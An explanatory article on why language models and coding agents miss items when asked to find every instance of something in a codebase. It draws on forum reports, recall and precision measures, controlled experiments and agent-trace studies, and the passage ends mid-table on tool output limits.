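# Verifying AI answers about codebases: why language models miss items when asked for every instance, and how much to check

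## What a complete list of instances in a codebase means

A codebase is the full set of source files for a piece of software. Developers regularly need to find every place in it where something occurs, such as every caller of a function they are about to change or every line that breaks a security rule. Many now ask a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that answers in words or code. Such a request is a find-every question. An answer that misses even one item is wrong, and language models often leave items out.

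A developer described such a case in *Multiple attempts are needed to find all the files*, a post on the user forum of the AI code editor Cursor. The developer knew that 26 files in a PHP project used a certain trait (a bundle of methods that a class can include) and asked Cursor to find them without revealing the number. The developer first asked for a thorough search for all the files, mentioning that there were several, and Cursor returned 7. The developer replied that there were more, and got 13. A third prompt, asking for a search of every file in every subdirectory, brought the list to 24, and a fourth brought it to 26.

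Neighbouring threads date the post to about September 2024. *No code block found" when using 'open in composer' button* quotes a version of the editor built on 18 September of that year, and the later *Cursor Not Indexing Entire Codebase* quotes a log entry from 10 October. The post is one person's report on an old version of one tool, so it is good evidence that the failure happens but no evidence of how often. The developer could keep pushing only because they knew the right number in advance. Somebody who didn't know it might have stopped at 7, and would have had even less reason to doubt the 24 files returned by a search of all subdirectories.

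### Recall, precision and F1

Each of the 26 files is an instance, a place in the code that satisfies the question. An instance that is missing from the model's list is an omission. An entry in the list that does not satisfy the question, such as a file that only mentions the trait in a comment, is an over-inclusion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a study of language models that write out sets of acceptable answers, score lists with three standard measures:

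- Recall is the number of correct entries divided by the number of true instances.
- Precision is the number of correct entries divided by the number of entries in the list.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which works out as twice the number of correct entries, divided by the length of the list plus the number of true instances.

The forum post gives only the number of files at each turn. If every listed file really used the trait, precision was 100 per cent throughout and the other figures follow:

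| Prompt | Files listed | Omissions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 19 | 27% | 0.42 |
| Second | 13 | 13 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Third | 24 | 2 | 92% | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 26 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

That assumption matters most for the last row. A list of 24 correct files and 2 wrong ones also has 26 entries, but its recall would still be 92 per cent, so a matching count does not prove that the list is correct.

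Recall and precision are each easy to maximise alone. A model that named a single correct file would have a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 4 per cent, while one that named every PHP file in the project would have perfect recall but a useless list. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low in both cases. The single-file answer has an F1 of 0.07, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 0.52. F1 is less helpful near the top of the scale. The third list scores 0.96, but a developer who relied on it to change the trait would have left two files unchanged.

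All these figures depend on a reference answer, the set of instances that the scorer treats as correct. In the forum case, the reference answer came from the developer's knowledge of the project.

### How a model gets to see the code

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Large codebases do not fit. The largest of the 13 codebases used in *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) had about 6.4 million lines. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, had a window of two million tokens, which is too small for that codebase even at one token per line. A model may also make poor use of text that does fit.

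So a person or a program has to choose what the model reads. Around the time of the forum post, Cursor's option for asking about a whole codebase ranked files by estimated relevance to the prompt and gave the model only the top-ranking passages. That works well for a question such as "where do we handle logins?", which a few good passages can answer. It works poorly for a find-every question, because an instance in a low-ranking file never reaches the model. This may be why the first list stopped at 7, though nobody in the thread established the cause. Another option is to give the model the code in batches. Nazari and colleagues had to do this with Gemini 3 Pro, which accepted at most 1,000 files per upload, and they warn that a split can separate files that only make sense together.

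An agent gets around the limit differently, by working in steps. It is a language model that calls a tool, reads the output and decides what to call next. When asked to find every instance of something, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code typically runs a series of searches over the files and compiles its answer from the results. The codebase no longer has to fit into the window, but the list depends on which searches the agent ran and how it interpreted their output.

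The most common of these tools is text search, which finds the lines that match a string or pattern. The classic program is grep, and ripgrep is a newer one. Text search checks every line of the files it reads, which makes it the natural choice for exhaustive work, but it may not read every file. According to *Search Issues*, a help page for VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is built, the editor's search skips whatever a project's .gitignore file covers. Developers use that file to list what Git, their version-control system, should leave out. The editor's search skips a covered file even if somebody has added it to Git, while Git's own search command may still search it. Two text searches for the same string can therefore give different results even when both work correctly.

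### Textual, symbol-based and semantic questions

Find-every questions differ in how much one has to know about a line of code to say whether it is an instance.

A textual question asks for every line that contains a given string. Take the string `--env-file`, an option that tells a program where to find its settings:

```
docker run --env-file .env web
```

Whether a line counts as an instance depends only on its characters, so a text search over the right files finds every one. Models still get such questions wrong. In *Search tool not finding all instances of a searched term (Composer 1.5)*, a report on a Cursor build of March 2026, a developer asked the model Composer 1.5 for all instances of this exact string in a workspace of about 195 files and received about 60 per cent of them. The editor's own search found the string in 11 files. After more prompting, the model ran ripgrep directly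 and found 12 files, five of which were missing from its first result. This search was for `env-file`, without the leading dashes, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. The agent had used a text search from the start, but that search had not covered the whole workspace. The developer said that no ignore file hid the missing files. The model guessed that its built-in search tool probably applied extra exclusions, but the thread closed without a diagnosis from Cursor's engineers.

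A symbol-based question asks for every use of one particular thing in the program, such as a function, whatever name it goes by at that point. Here is a short example in Python, for the question "where do we call the billing module's `charge` function?":

```python
from billing import charge
from billing import charge as bill

charge(order)        # an instance
bill(order)          # an instance under another name
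battery.charge(20)   # another function with the same name
```

A text search for `charge(` returns the first call and the battery but misses `bill(order)`, so recall and precision are both 50 per cent, even though the searcher was not careless. A correct answer requires tracing each name to what it refers to. The PHP question from the forum raises the same problem, because PHP also lets a file import a trait under a different name.

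A semantic question asks what the code does or allows, and there may be no name to search for. Nazari and colleagues take their main example from a published set of rules for secure Java code: "Which constructors in my codebase call overridable methods?" A constructor sets up a new object. An overridable method is one that a subclass, a more specialised version of the class, can replace with its own.

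```java
class Shape {
    Shape() { draw(); }      // an instance
    void draw() { }
}

class Log {
    Log() { open(); }        // not an instance
    private void open() { }
}
```

The two constructors look alike, but only the first breaks the rule. A subclass of `Shape` may supply its own `draw`, which would then run before the subclass has finished setting itself up, whereas `open` is private, so no subclass can replace it. Finding every instance requires finding all the constructors, working out which methods each one calls, and checking whether a subclass could replace any of them. The code needed for that last check is often elsewhere in the file or in another file. Text search can help with each step, but no single pattern can identify the instances.

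Nazari and colleagues put this question to two products, about a codebase with four true instances. Gemini 3 Pro reported eight locations and Claude Code reported two, all of them wrong, so recall and precision were zero for both. Claude Code's answer also varied from run to run. The researchers chose this single question to motivate a tool they had built, and both products ran on models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about average performance. It does show that a plausible-looking list can be entirely wrong when the instances share no common text.

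### When the true answer is itself uncertain

The examples so far have assumed that a correct list exists and that somebody could in principle write it down. This is nearly always true for textual questions, once one has said which files count. It is less often true for symbol-based questions. A Python program can pick a function by a name it receives while running, and then you can't tell from the source code alone whether it ever picks `charge`. The forum question is ambiguous in a different way. If a class uses the trait, its subclasses inherit the trait's methods, and it is unclear whether a subclass's file also counts as using the trait. The developer had 26 files in mind, but another developer on the same project could defend a higher number.

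Vague criteria are a bigger problem. One of the questions Nazari and colleagues tested was which code builds a web cookie from an "untrusted" parameter of a web request. One reader will count every value that arrives from outside, another only the values that the program has not checked, and a third may exempt requests from the company's own servers. A list that is complete under one reading omits instances or includes extra ones under another. The researchers attribute many of the differences between their tool's answers and the reference answers to ambiguities like this. They also mention that functions that return personally identifiable information can hardly be listed exhaustively. The remedy is to replace the vague word with a predicate, a rule for deciding whether any given candidate is an instance. Choosing the rule is a human judgement, which people can then debate openly.

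A precise question does not guarantee a correct reference answer either. SpotBugs, an open-source program that looks for common mistakes in Java code, has a detector for final classes (which cannot have subclasses) that contain protected fields (which exist mainly for subclasses to use). The criterion is unambiguous, but Nazari and colleagues found that the detector missed obvious instances, including one in SpotBugs' own test files. A study that used SpotBugs as its reference would penalise a model for listing that class, and could still give full recall to a model that left it out. When a reference omits instances in this way, measured precision is too low and measured recall can be too high or too low.

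### Why a missing entry is harder to catch than a wrong one

Suppose Cursor's first answer had listed the seven correct files and three others that only mention the trait in a comment. The developer could open all ten and delete the three that do not belong, which would raise precision from 70 to 100 per cent. The list would then look more trustworthy, but recall would stay at 27 per cent because the other 19 correct files were never on it.

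Chen and colleagues distinguish wrong entries from omissions by what a reviewer can point at. Anyone can challenge a wrong entry because it is in the list, but to discover an omission, the reviewer has to find the missing item, which is the task the model was supposed to do. The work of checking for wrong entries grows with the length of the list, while the work of checking for omissions grows with the size of the codebase, unless the reviewer has some independent way to narrow the search. In experiments where reviewers looked for both kinds of error, omissions were harder to spot.

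Gemini listed eight constructors, and all eight were wrong. A careful developer who checked them would reject every one and end up with an empty list. The developer would naturally conclude that the codebase has no violations, when it has four.

Lists usually come without a warning that they may be incomplete, so a developer who asks for all the files and receives seven will assume that there are only seven. A statement, open or implied, that a list leaves nothing out is a completeness claim. The harm a false claim does depends on the task. If a developer renames a function and misses a caller, the compiler or a failing test will often reveal the mistake within minutes. A missed violation of a security rule usually produces no error message, and the program keeps running with the flaw.

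## Controlled experiments on lists whose full answer is known

When an agent misses a file in a real repository, it is hard to tell why. Its search may have skipped a folder, the question may have been vague, or the model may have read the right line and still left the file out. Researchers can separate these causes with small constructed tasks whose full answers a program can compute. Most of these tasks use words, numbers or short texts instead of code.

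### Judging an item and writing a list

Chen and colleagues start from two ways of using the same model. To judge, the model sees one candidate and answers yes or no. To list, it chooses a first item, then a next one, and after each item it also chooses whether to go on or stop. They write the probability of a particular list as a product:

```
P(list) = P(item 1) × P(item 2 | item 1) × ... × P(item k | items 1 to k-1)
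          × P(stop | items 1 to k)
```

The vertical bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the question. Suppose the question asks which of the words *letter, branch, tooth, river, glass* contain a double letter. The probability of the answer "letter, tooth, glass" is the product of four probabilities: starting with "letter", continuing with "tooth" after "letter", continuing with "glass" after those two, and then stopping. At each point the probabilities of all continuations, including stopping, add up to 1. If the model has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after "tooth", 90 per cent is left for "glass" and everything else.

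The stopping factor is easy to overlook. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models pick, includes it because the answer "1" is also the beginning of the answer "17". Similarly, a list of 7 files can be the beginning of a list of 26, and it becomes the whole answer only if the model stops there. Little in the list itself shows whether the model was right to stop. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing freely in one pass "has no principled criterion" for completeness, and that unlimited space for the answer would not change this.

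Small stopping errors add up quickly. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a model that never lists a wrong item and never skips one, but has a 3 per cent chance of stopping too early after each item. A 5-item list offers four opportunities to stop early, so it is complete with a probability of 0.97 to the power of 4, or 89 per cent. A 26-item list offers 25 opportunities:

| True instances | Chance that the list is complete | Average recall |
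|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 94% |
| 26 | 47% | 70% |
| 100 | 5% | 32% |

A developer who tried this model on a few questions with short lists as answers would find it fairly reliable, but would get incomplete answers to more than half of the questions with 26-item lists. To complete 95 per cent of those lists, the model would need only about a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping early at each item. A real model's chance of stopping may vary from item to item, and real models make other mistakes too.

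### Fifteen words and a rule

Chen and colleagues built 240 tasks to measure the difference between judging and listing. Each task gave a model 15 English words in random order and one of four rules: the word contains a double letter, has at least eight letters, contains "th", or ends in "s". A program computed the reference answer, which averaged about five words. The researchers scored listing by asking for every matching word in one answer, and judging by asking the same model about one word at a time. They then repeated the experiment with lists of integers and the rules "even", "divisible by 3", "greater than 50" and "prime".

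The main test subjects were four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. The sizes run from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All four answered at once, without writing out any reasoning. These are their F1 scores:

| Model | Words, listing | Words, judging | Integers, listing | Integers, judging |
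|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.660 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 1.000 |

The 7B and 72B models judged every integer correctly, so they could apply the rules, but their lists of integers scored only 0.70 and 0.79. The word results are harder to interpret because the models also misjudged some individual words, which accounts for some of the errors in their lists. Larger models wrote better lists, but the gap between judging and listing words narrowed only from 0.34 at 3B to 0.29 at 72B.

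The gap also appeared in open models from other developers, ranging from 0.04 for Mistral 7B to 0.34 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Rewording the request helped somewhat, but the 14B model's listing score ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 across four phrasings, well below its judging score of 0.76. The rule for what to list mattered more than the phrasing. The 72B model scored 0.73 when it listed words of at least eight letters but only 0.32 for words ending in "s", which a text search finds perfectly.

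### Why the lists were wrong

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the lists were too long. Chen and colleagues tested whether the training that turns a model into an assistant also teaches it to give short, incomplete answers. They gave the same prompt to the 7B assistant and to its base version, which lacks that training, and the F1 scores were almost the same (0.382 and 0.384). The correct answers averaged 4.9 words, but the assistant listed 6.8 on average and the base version 8.5. A list that is too long and still has an F1 below 0.4 must include many wrong words as well as omit right ones. At this model size, the experiment therefore measures over-inclusions as much as omissions.

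The smallest model, the 3B, also had trouble copying. Of the words it wrote, 42 per cent were not among the 15 it had seen, compared with 1 per cent for the 14B model.

In another test, the researchers replaced the free list with a form on which the model had to mark every word true or false. The form fixes the length of the answer, so the model no longer decides when to stop. This raised the 14B model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53, which is a real gain but far short of its judging score. (The free-list score is lower here than in the table above because this test used a different prompt format and a different limit on the length of the answer.)

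A similar comparison that included the largest model gave a more striking result. The models listed the matching words, wrote yes or no for all 15 words in one answer, or judged each word in a separate request. The researchers scored the "yes" words for each task as a list, so the last column differs slightly from the judging scores above.

| Model | Matching words only | Yes or no for all 15 in one answer | One request per word |
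|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

For the 72B model, the gap almost disappeared when it had to write a verdict on every word. The 7B model did much better with separate requests. So the larger model could handle 15 decisions in one answer, as long as it wrote each one down. When it wrote only the matches, it could skip a word without leaving any sign of it. A developer with 15 candidate lines of code would therefore probably do better to ask for a verdict on each line than to ask which lines match.

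Asking repeatedly also helps, as it did for the Cursor user with the 26 files. When the researchers let the 72B model vary its wording and pooled 16 lists, recall rose from 0.54 for a single list to 0.84. Judging one word at a time gave a recall of about 0.98. Pooling also collects the wrong words from all 16 lists, which recall does not count.

In other experiments, even small models could write complete lists under favourable conditions. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models read passages of about 10,000 tokens that contained between one and ten records, each giving a city and a score. They had to list every record once, in the order of the passage, without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B got the whole list right in 297 of 300 cases, and Google's Gemma-4-E4B in 229. The records stated their facts outright, so the models could copy them one after another without applying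 a rule.

The 14B model did well when Chen and colleagues asked it for all whole numbers within a range that satisfied some condition, such as those between 20 and 80 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. Its recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.99, although the correct lists averaged ten numbers. Being able to work through the numbers in counting order may have helped, but order can't be the full explanation, because a model could also go through 15 words in the order shown.

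### Writing the rule instead of the list

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write the rule as a short Python function, which the researchers then ran over the same 15 words. For the double-letter rule, such a function could look like this:

```python
def accepts(w):
    return any(a == b for a, b in zip(w, w[1:]))
```

The program compares each letter with the next and accepts the word if any two match. With this method, the 3B, 7B and 14B models reached F1 scores of 0.999, 0.978 and 0.999. The researchers did not run the 72B model. The 3B model's own lists scored 0.26, but the program it wrote produced nearly perfect ones. The program was also more accurate than the model's judgement of single words, because the computer applies the rule the same way every time and does not stop early.

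The prompt had stated the rule exactly, so the models only had to translate it into Python. They did far worse when they had to work out the rule from a description. In a further experiment, the models read descriptions of programming tasks and wrote a test suite for each. A test suite is also a kind of rule, because its automatic checks should accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. The Qwen2.5 models' suites accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of correct solutions to 164 tasks, although the same models judged individual solutions with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. Of the 14B model's suites, 70 per cent rejected the reference solution because they expected a wrong result or required something that wasn't in the task description, such as an error message for badly formed input.

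Both situations occur in find-every questions. "Every line that contains `--env-file`" is already a predicate and only needs to be translated into a search command. "Every place where we trust user input" is a description, and a model that turns it into a query may invent requirements or leave some out. If it does, the computer will consistently apply the wrong rule. But a developer can read the query and object to it, which is much easier than finding the gaps in a list.

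### Reasoning before answering

All the results so far come from models that answered immediately. Many newer models can first write out intermediate steps, which developers call reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested two commercial models on the word lists in July 2026, first with reasoning switched off and then at a low setting:

| Model | Reasoning | Listing F1 | Judging F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
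| GPT-5.1 | off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.1 | low | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap for GPT-5.1, and the small remaining difference is within the margin of error. The researchers think the models use the extra text to apply the rule to each word in turn, so listing becomes a series of judgments. This fits the 72B model's improvement when it had to write a verdict on every word.

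The study's main result, a large gap that persists as models grow, therefore holds for older open models that answer in one shot without reasoning, but not for a 2026 model that reasons about a short list with a clear rule. The researchers had to leave out Google's Gemini 3 models because the study's original conditions exclude reasoning, and Google does not let users turn it off.

Reasoning improved the test suites less reliably. On 80 of the programming tasks, it raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86. The F1 of GPT-5.1's suites fell from 0.56 to 0.48, but that drop was too small to distinguish from chance. A model can apply a rule like "ends in s" to each word in turn, but careful work helps less if it has misread the rule.

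### When the text is long

A model can easily write a line of reasoning about each of 15 words, but it may not have room to do so for thousands of items. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with long documents made of many short texts, such as phone messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user ID. The questions depend on all or most of the texts. For example, a model may have to say how many messages are spam, which topic is the most common, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. The researchers chose texts that are easy to classify one at a time.

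OOLONG's answers are single numbers, labels, dates or users, so the benchmark does not measure the recall of a list. It does measure much of the work behind one, because a model that overlooks a spam message will usually miscount. For numerical answers, a count that is off by one earns 0.75 points instead of 1, and a count that is off by two earns 0.56. The table shows average scores out of 100 for four models on these constructed documents, with 400 questions at each length:

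| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

All four models are advertised as accepting documents longer than 128,000 tokens. To find out whether the models had trouble with classifying the texts or with combining the results, Bertsch and colleagues ran a version with the correct label next to every text. The labels raised scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model. The models' main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant texts and adding them up.

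Some of the low scores reflect unanswered questions rather than wrong answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 45 per cent of the questions and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. It attempted only 32 per cent of the questions at that length and got 53 per cent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 45 per cent right. A refusal is inconvenient, but a developer can see it, so GPT-5.2's low score overstates the risk of relying on it.

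The researchers also found that GPT-5-nano, a small model, did better with a high reasoning setting than a low one on short documents, but that the setting made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. They suspect that the model can write out a label for every text only while it has enough space left.

The task is still hard for newer models when they read the document directly. *LongHarness Bench* (September 2026) reports a score of 64 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on 50 OOLONG questions with documents of 128,000 tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) found that GPT-5.4's performance began to decline at about 40,000 tokens.

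When GPT-5.6-sol worked as an agent, with tools for handling the document, its score in *LongHarness Bench* rose from 64 per cent to between 70 and 86 per cent, depending on the set-up. With only 50 questions, the rise to 70 per cent amounts to three answers, but 86 per cent is a clear improvement. The best set-up, a simple agent called mini-swe-agent, was also cheaper than direct reading, at 22 cents per question instead of 69.

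*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) found a similar gain for the older GPT-5, on 199 questions with documents of up to four million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent when given the full text and 81 per cent in a set-up where agents can pass parts of the work to further agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 90 per cent in the same set-up. A low score for direct reading is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model can do with suitable tools.

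### Length without distraction

Longer documents usually also contain more irrelevant material, more items to count and more places to look. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems. They checked separately whether the models could still repeat the original information word for word.

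Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, could do so for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at the greatest length, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 per cent. The filler in that test was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked the model from taking in the filler, leaving only the distance between the information and the question. On a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's accuracy then dropped from 97 per cent with no filler to 47 per cent with 30,000 tokens of it.

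Longer inputs hurt the commercial models less. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved the addition task perfectly at every length. On arithmetic word problems, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini gained 6. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none of the tasks involves producing a list. So although the study is good evidence that length alone can harm a small open model, it is only weak evidence about a current model reading code.

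The remedy it proposes is easy enough to try anyway. The model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers in a fresh conversation that contains only those passages and the question. On word problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 36 to 67 per cent. A developer can do the same by pasting only the candidate functions into a new conversation. This may help the model judge them correctly, but it cannot recover an instance that was left out of the selection.

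### When the model has to find the candidates

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that require searching for candidates, whereas the word and number lists gave the model every candidate. One question asks which directors have worked with the actress Saoirse Ronan on two or more films. The researchers generated 3,600 such questions from a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each question began as a small program whose output was the reference answer. The models could search Wikipedia any number of times before answering.

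Half of the questions contain a name that could refer to several things, such as a film title that more than one film shares. The other half have one clear meaning and an average of 8.8 correct answers. These are the results of five of the ten models on the clear questions, where "exact match" is the share of lists with no omissions and no over-inclusions:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
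|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Even the weakest of these models listed mostly correct answers. The models differed much more in how many answers they missed, and all ten had lower recall than precision. GPT-5's average precision and recall correspond to an F1 of about 0.8, but almost four out of five of its lists contained at least one error. On the ambiguous questions, its precision stayed at 0.91 while its recall fell to 0.48, because it often covered only some of the possible meanings.

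Human checkers examined a sample of the clear questions and found 91.6 per cent of the reference answers correct. A few of the apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference, but not nearly enough to explain an exact match of 0.21.

Ji and colleagues also examined why answers were missing. In 71 per cent of GPT-5's failures, the documents it retrieved did not contain all the correct answers. Only 12 per cent involved the model leaving out an answer that was in those documents. (One failure can involve both.) The word-list experiments isolated the step of turning candidates into a list, but that step caused only a small part of the failures here. Most missing answers were never among the candidates, so a final check of what the model had read would not have found them.

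Having models write rules as code can make their lists less complete. In one attempted remedy, the researchers gave the models a second tool that ran formal-language queries directly on the fact database. This should have produced complete lists, but GPT-5's recall on the clear questions fell from 0.71 to 0.28, and the other models in the test also did worse. The models wrote queries with syntax errors or used the wrong codes for people and relations. The Python functions for the word lists needed no such codes. A query over a real codebase falls between these two cases, because the model usually knows the query language but has to get the project's own names right.

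### From constructed tasks to real repositories

These experiments can establish causes. The 72B model had an F1 of 0.48 when it listed matching words and 0.71 when it labeled the same words. The model, words and rule were the same and the reference answer was certain, so the form of the answer must have caused the difference. We can't tell from the Cursor user's missing files whether the form of the answer caused those omissions.

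The same control makes the numbers a poor predictor of performance on real repositories. A developer's question can be harder than a word-list task, because the candidates are scattered over thousands of files and the rule may be vague. It can also be easier, because an agent can run a text search that checks every line and lists every match.

Tools can improve or worsen results, depending on the task. They helped with OOLONG's constructed documents, but Bertsch and colleagues also asked questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, such as how often a certain spell occurs. There GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a keyword-search tool and at most five steps than when it read one or two whole transcripts. Players may refer to the same spell in different words or mention it again long after it was cast, so a handful of searches can easily miss something. *LongHarness Bench*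 likewise found that on its four tasks, each way of equipping GPT-5.6-sol with tools improved some results and worsened others. How often an agent misses instances in a codebase therefore depends on the searches it runs there, so it can't be estimated from a test on a list of 15 words.

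## Traces of agents searching a repository

Most coding agents keep a record of each run, called a trace. It contains, in order, the developer's request, every tool call and its output, and the model's messages. If an instance is missing from the final list, the trace often shows where the agent lost it.

In *How We Improved Agentic Search*, Drenova counted 202,142 tool calls in agent traces from one open-source project and found that 49 per cent were searches or file reads. About half of those calls read files, and most of the rest were text searches and shell commands such as `find` and `ls`. Drenova's company, Entire, develops search tools for agents and so has an interest in the subject, but it published the data behind the count.

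### One question from search to answer

Suppose a developer asks an agent for every call to the billing module's `charge` function, and the codebase contains 40. The agent searches for `charge(`, which misses calls that use another name. The search tool cuts off the end of a long result. The model then reads only part of one file and mistakes a call in another file for a call to a different function. Finally, it leaves out a call that it had correctly identified.

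| Step | Share that survives | Instances left |
|---|---|---|
| The search pattern matches the call | 90% | 36.0 |
| The tool passes the match to the model | 95% | 34.2 |
| The model reads the code and recognises the call | 95% | 32.5 |
| The final answer includes the call | 98% | 31.8 |

The developer gets about 32 of the 40 calls, a recall of 80 per cent, even though no step loses more than a tenth of the calls that reach it. A perfect search pattern would raise the total to about 35, while a perfect final answer would add less than one call.

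Real agents usually search more than once, and they can find an instance if any one of the searches returns it. Extra searches help if they look for different names, but five variations on `charge(` will all miss a call to a function named `bill`.

### When the search misses the code

*ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark that records which code agents inspect while they fix bugs, includes an example from Django, a Python web framework whose code for MySQL, SQLite and Oracle databases ignored the same time-zone setting. An agent called OpenHands searched for the name of a database function that only the MySQL code uses, so it found only that code. A directory listing had also shown the SQLite and Oracle folders, but the agent did not follow them up. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but then fixed it only for MySQL.

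One example cannot show how common such misses are. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,621 wrong answers to questions about 15 repositories. It tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in two set-ups. In one, the agent searched an index that ranks passages by similarity to a query. In the other, a main agent could hand the searching to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window that reports back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the trace of each failure to assign a cause, and its labels agreed well with those of two researchers on a sample of 400.

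| Main cause of the wrong answer | Index search | Search with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never found the right code | 53.6% | 24.4% |
| The agent answered after little or no reading | 18.1% | 6.0% |
| The agent misread the right code | 17.1% | 5.4% |
| The hand-off between the agents failed | 0% | 41.8% |
| The agent got stuck or its tools returned errors | 11.3% | 22.4% |

The index agents that never found the right code made 12.6 tool calls on average before answering, so they had not given up early. Most of the questions in this test asked how part of a program works, so the percentages indicate where agents go wrong but not how many items they omit from lists. The index set-up also answered more questions correctly, 65 per cent against 46 per cent. That advantage may not carry over to questions that ask for every instance, because ranked passages are poorly suited to them.

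A search may also skip files or fail. According to Anthropic's documentation as of 5 December 2026, Claude Code's Grep tool, which searches text, skips files covered by a project's .gitignore, while its Glob tool, which finds files by name, includes them. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code normally runs `find` and `grep` in the shell instead.

Until version 2.1.208, Claude Code also returned "No files found" when Grep rejected a badly formed pattern, even if the files contained the text. The model could not distinguish this from a valid search with no matches. Newer versions return an error, so the model can correct the pattern and search again.

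### How much agents rely on familiar names

An agent chooses its search words partly based on what its model learned about the project in training. Training data usually includes many copies of code from popular projects such as Django, but not a company's private code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the word-list experiments) tested how much this familiarity matters by disguising well-known repositories without changing what the programs do.

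The most effective disguise was renaming. Django's class `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing "Query" would change to match. A translation layer showed the agent the new names and changed the names in its commands back to the originals. The researchers also reworded the bug reports, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did. They ran the projects' tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten programs worked as before and still had the bug.

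The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The table shows how many bugs each model fixed and how many actions, such as searches, file reads and edits, it took per task.

| Model | Fixed, original | Fixed, new names only | Fixed, all changes | Actions, original | Actions, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
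| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |

More than 80 per cent of the extra actions went into exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent reached the same fix in 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones. With the original names, it went almost straight to the right folder and searched for a typical Django method name.

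The new names may also have made the code harder for anyone to understand, since "LedgerSuite" is a poor description of a set of database queries. To test this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model fixed 19 of them (17.3 per cent) whether or not they were disguised. That supports familiarity as the explanation, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect of the names themselves.

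Agents therefore probably navigate famous open-source projects, which supply most benchmarks, more easily than private code. The effect was smaller when the models only had to answer questions. GPT-5.4-mini's average score on 144 questions about three repositories fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's hardly changed. A developer can partly make up for an agent's unfamiliarity with the code by telling it which names the project uses, including aliases and wrapper functions.

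### When the tool cuts off its output

Coding agents limit how much output goes to the model, because long output is expensive and fills the context window. These are the limits that the makers of three widely used agents document:

| Agent | Operation | Limit | What the model receives when output is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Finding files by name with Glob | 100 files | A flag that the list is incomplete |
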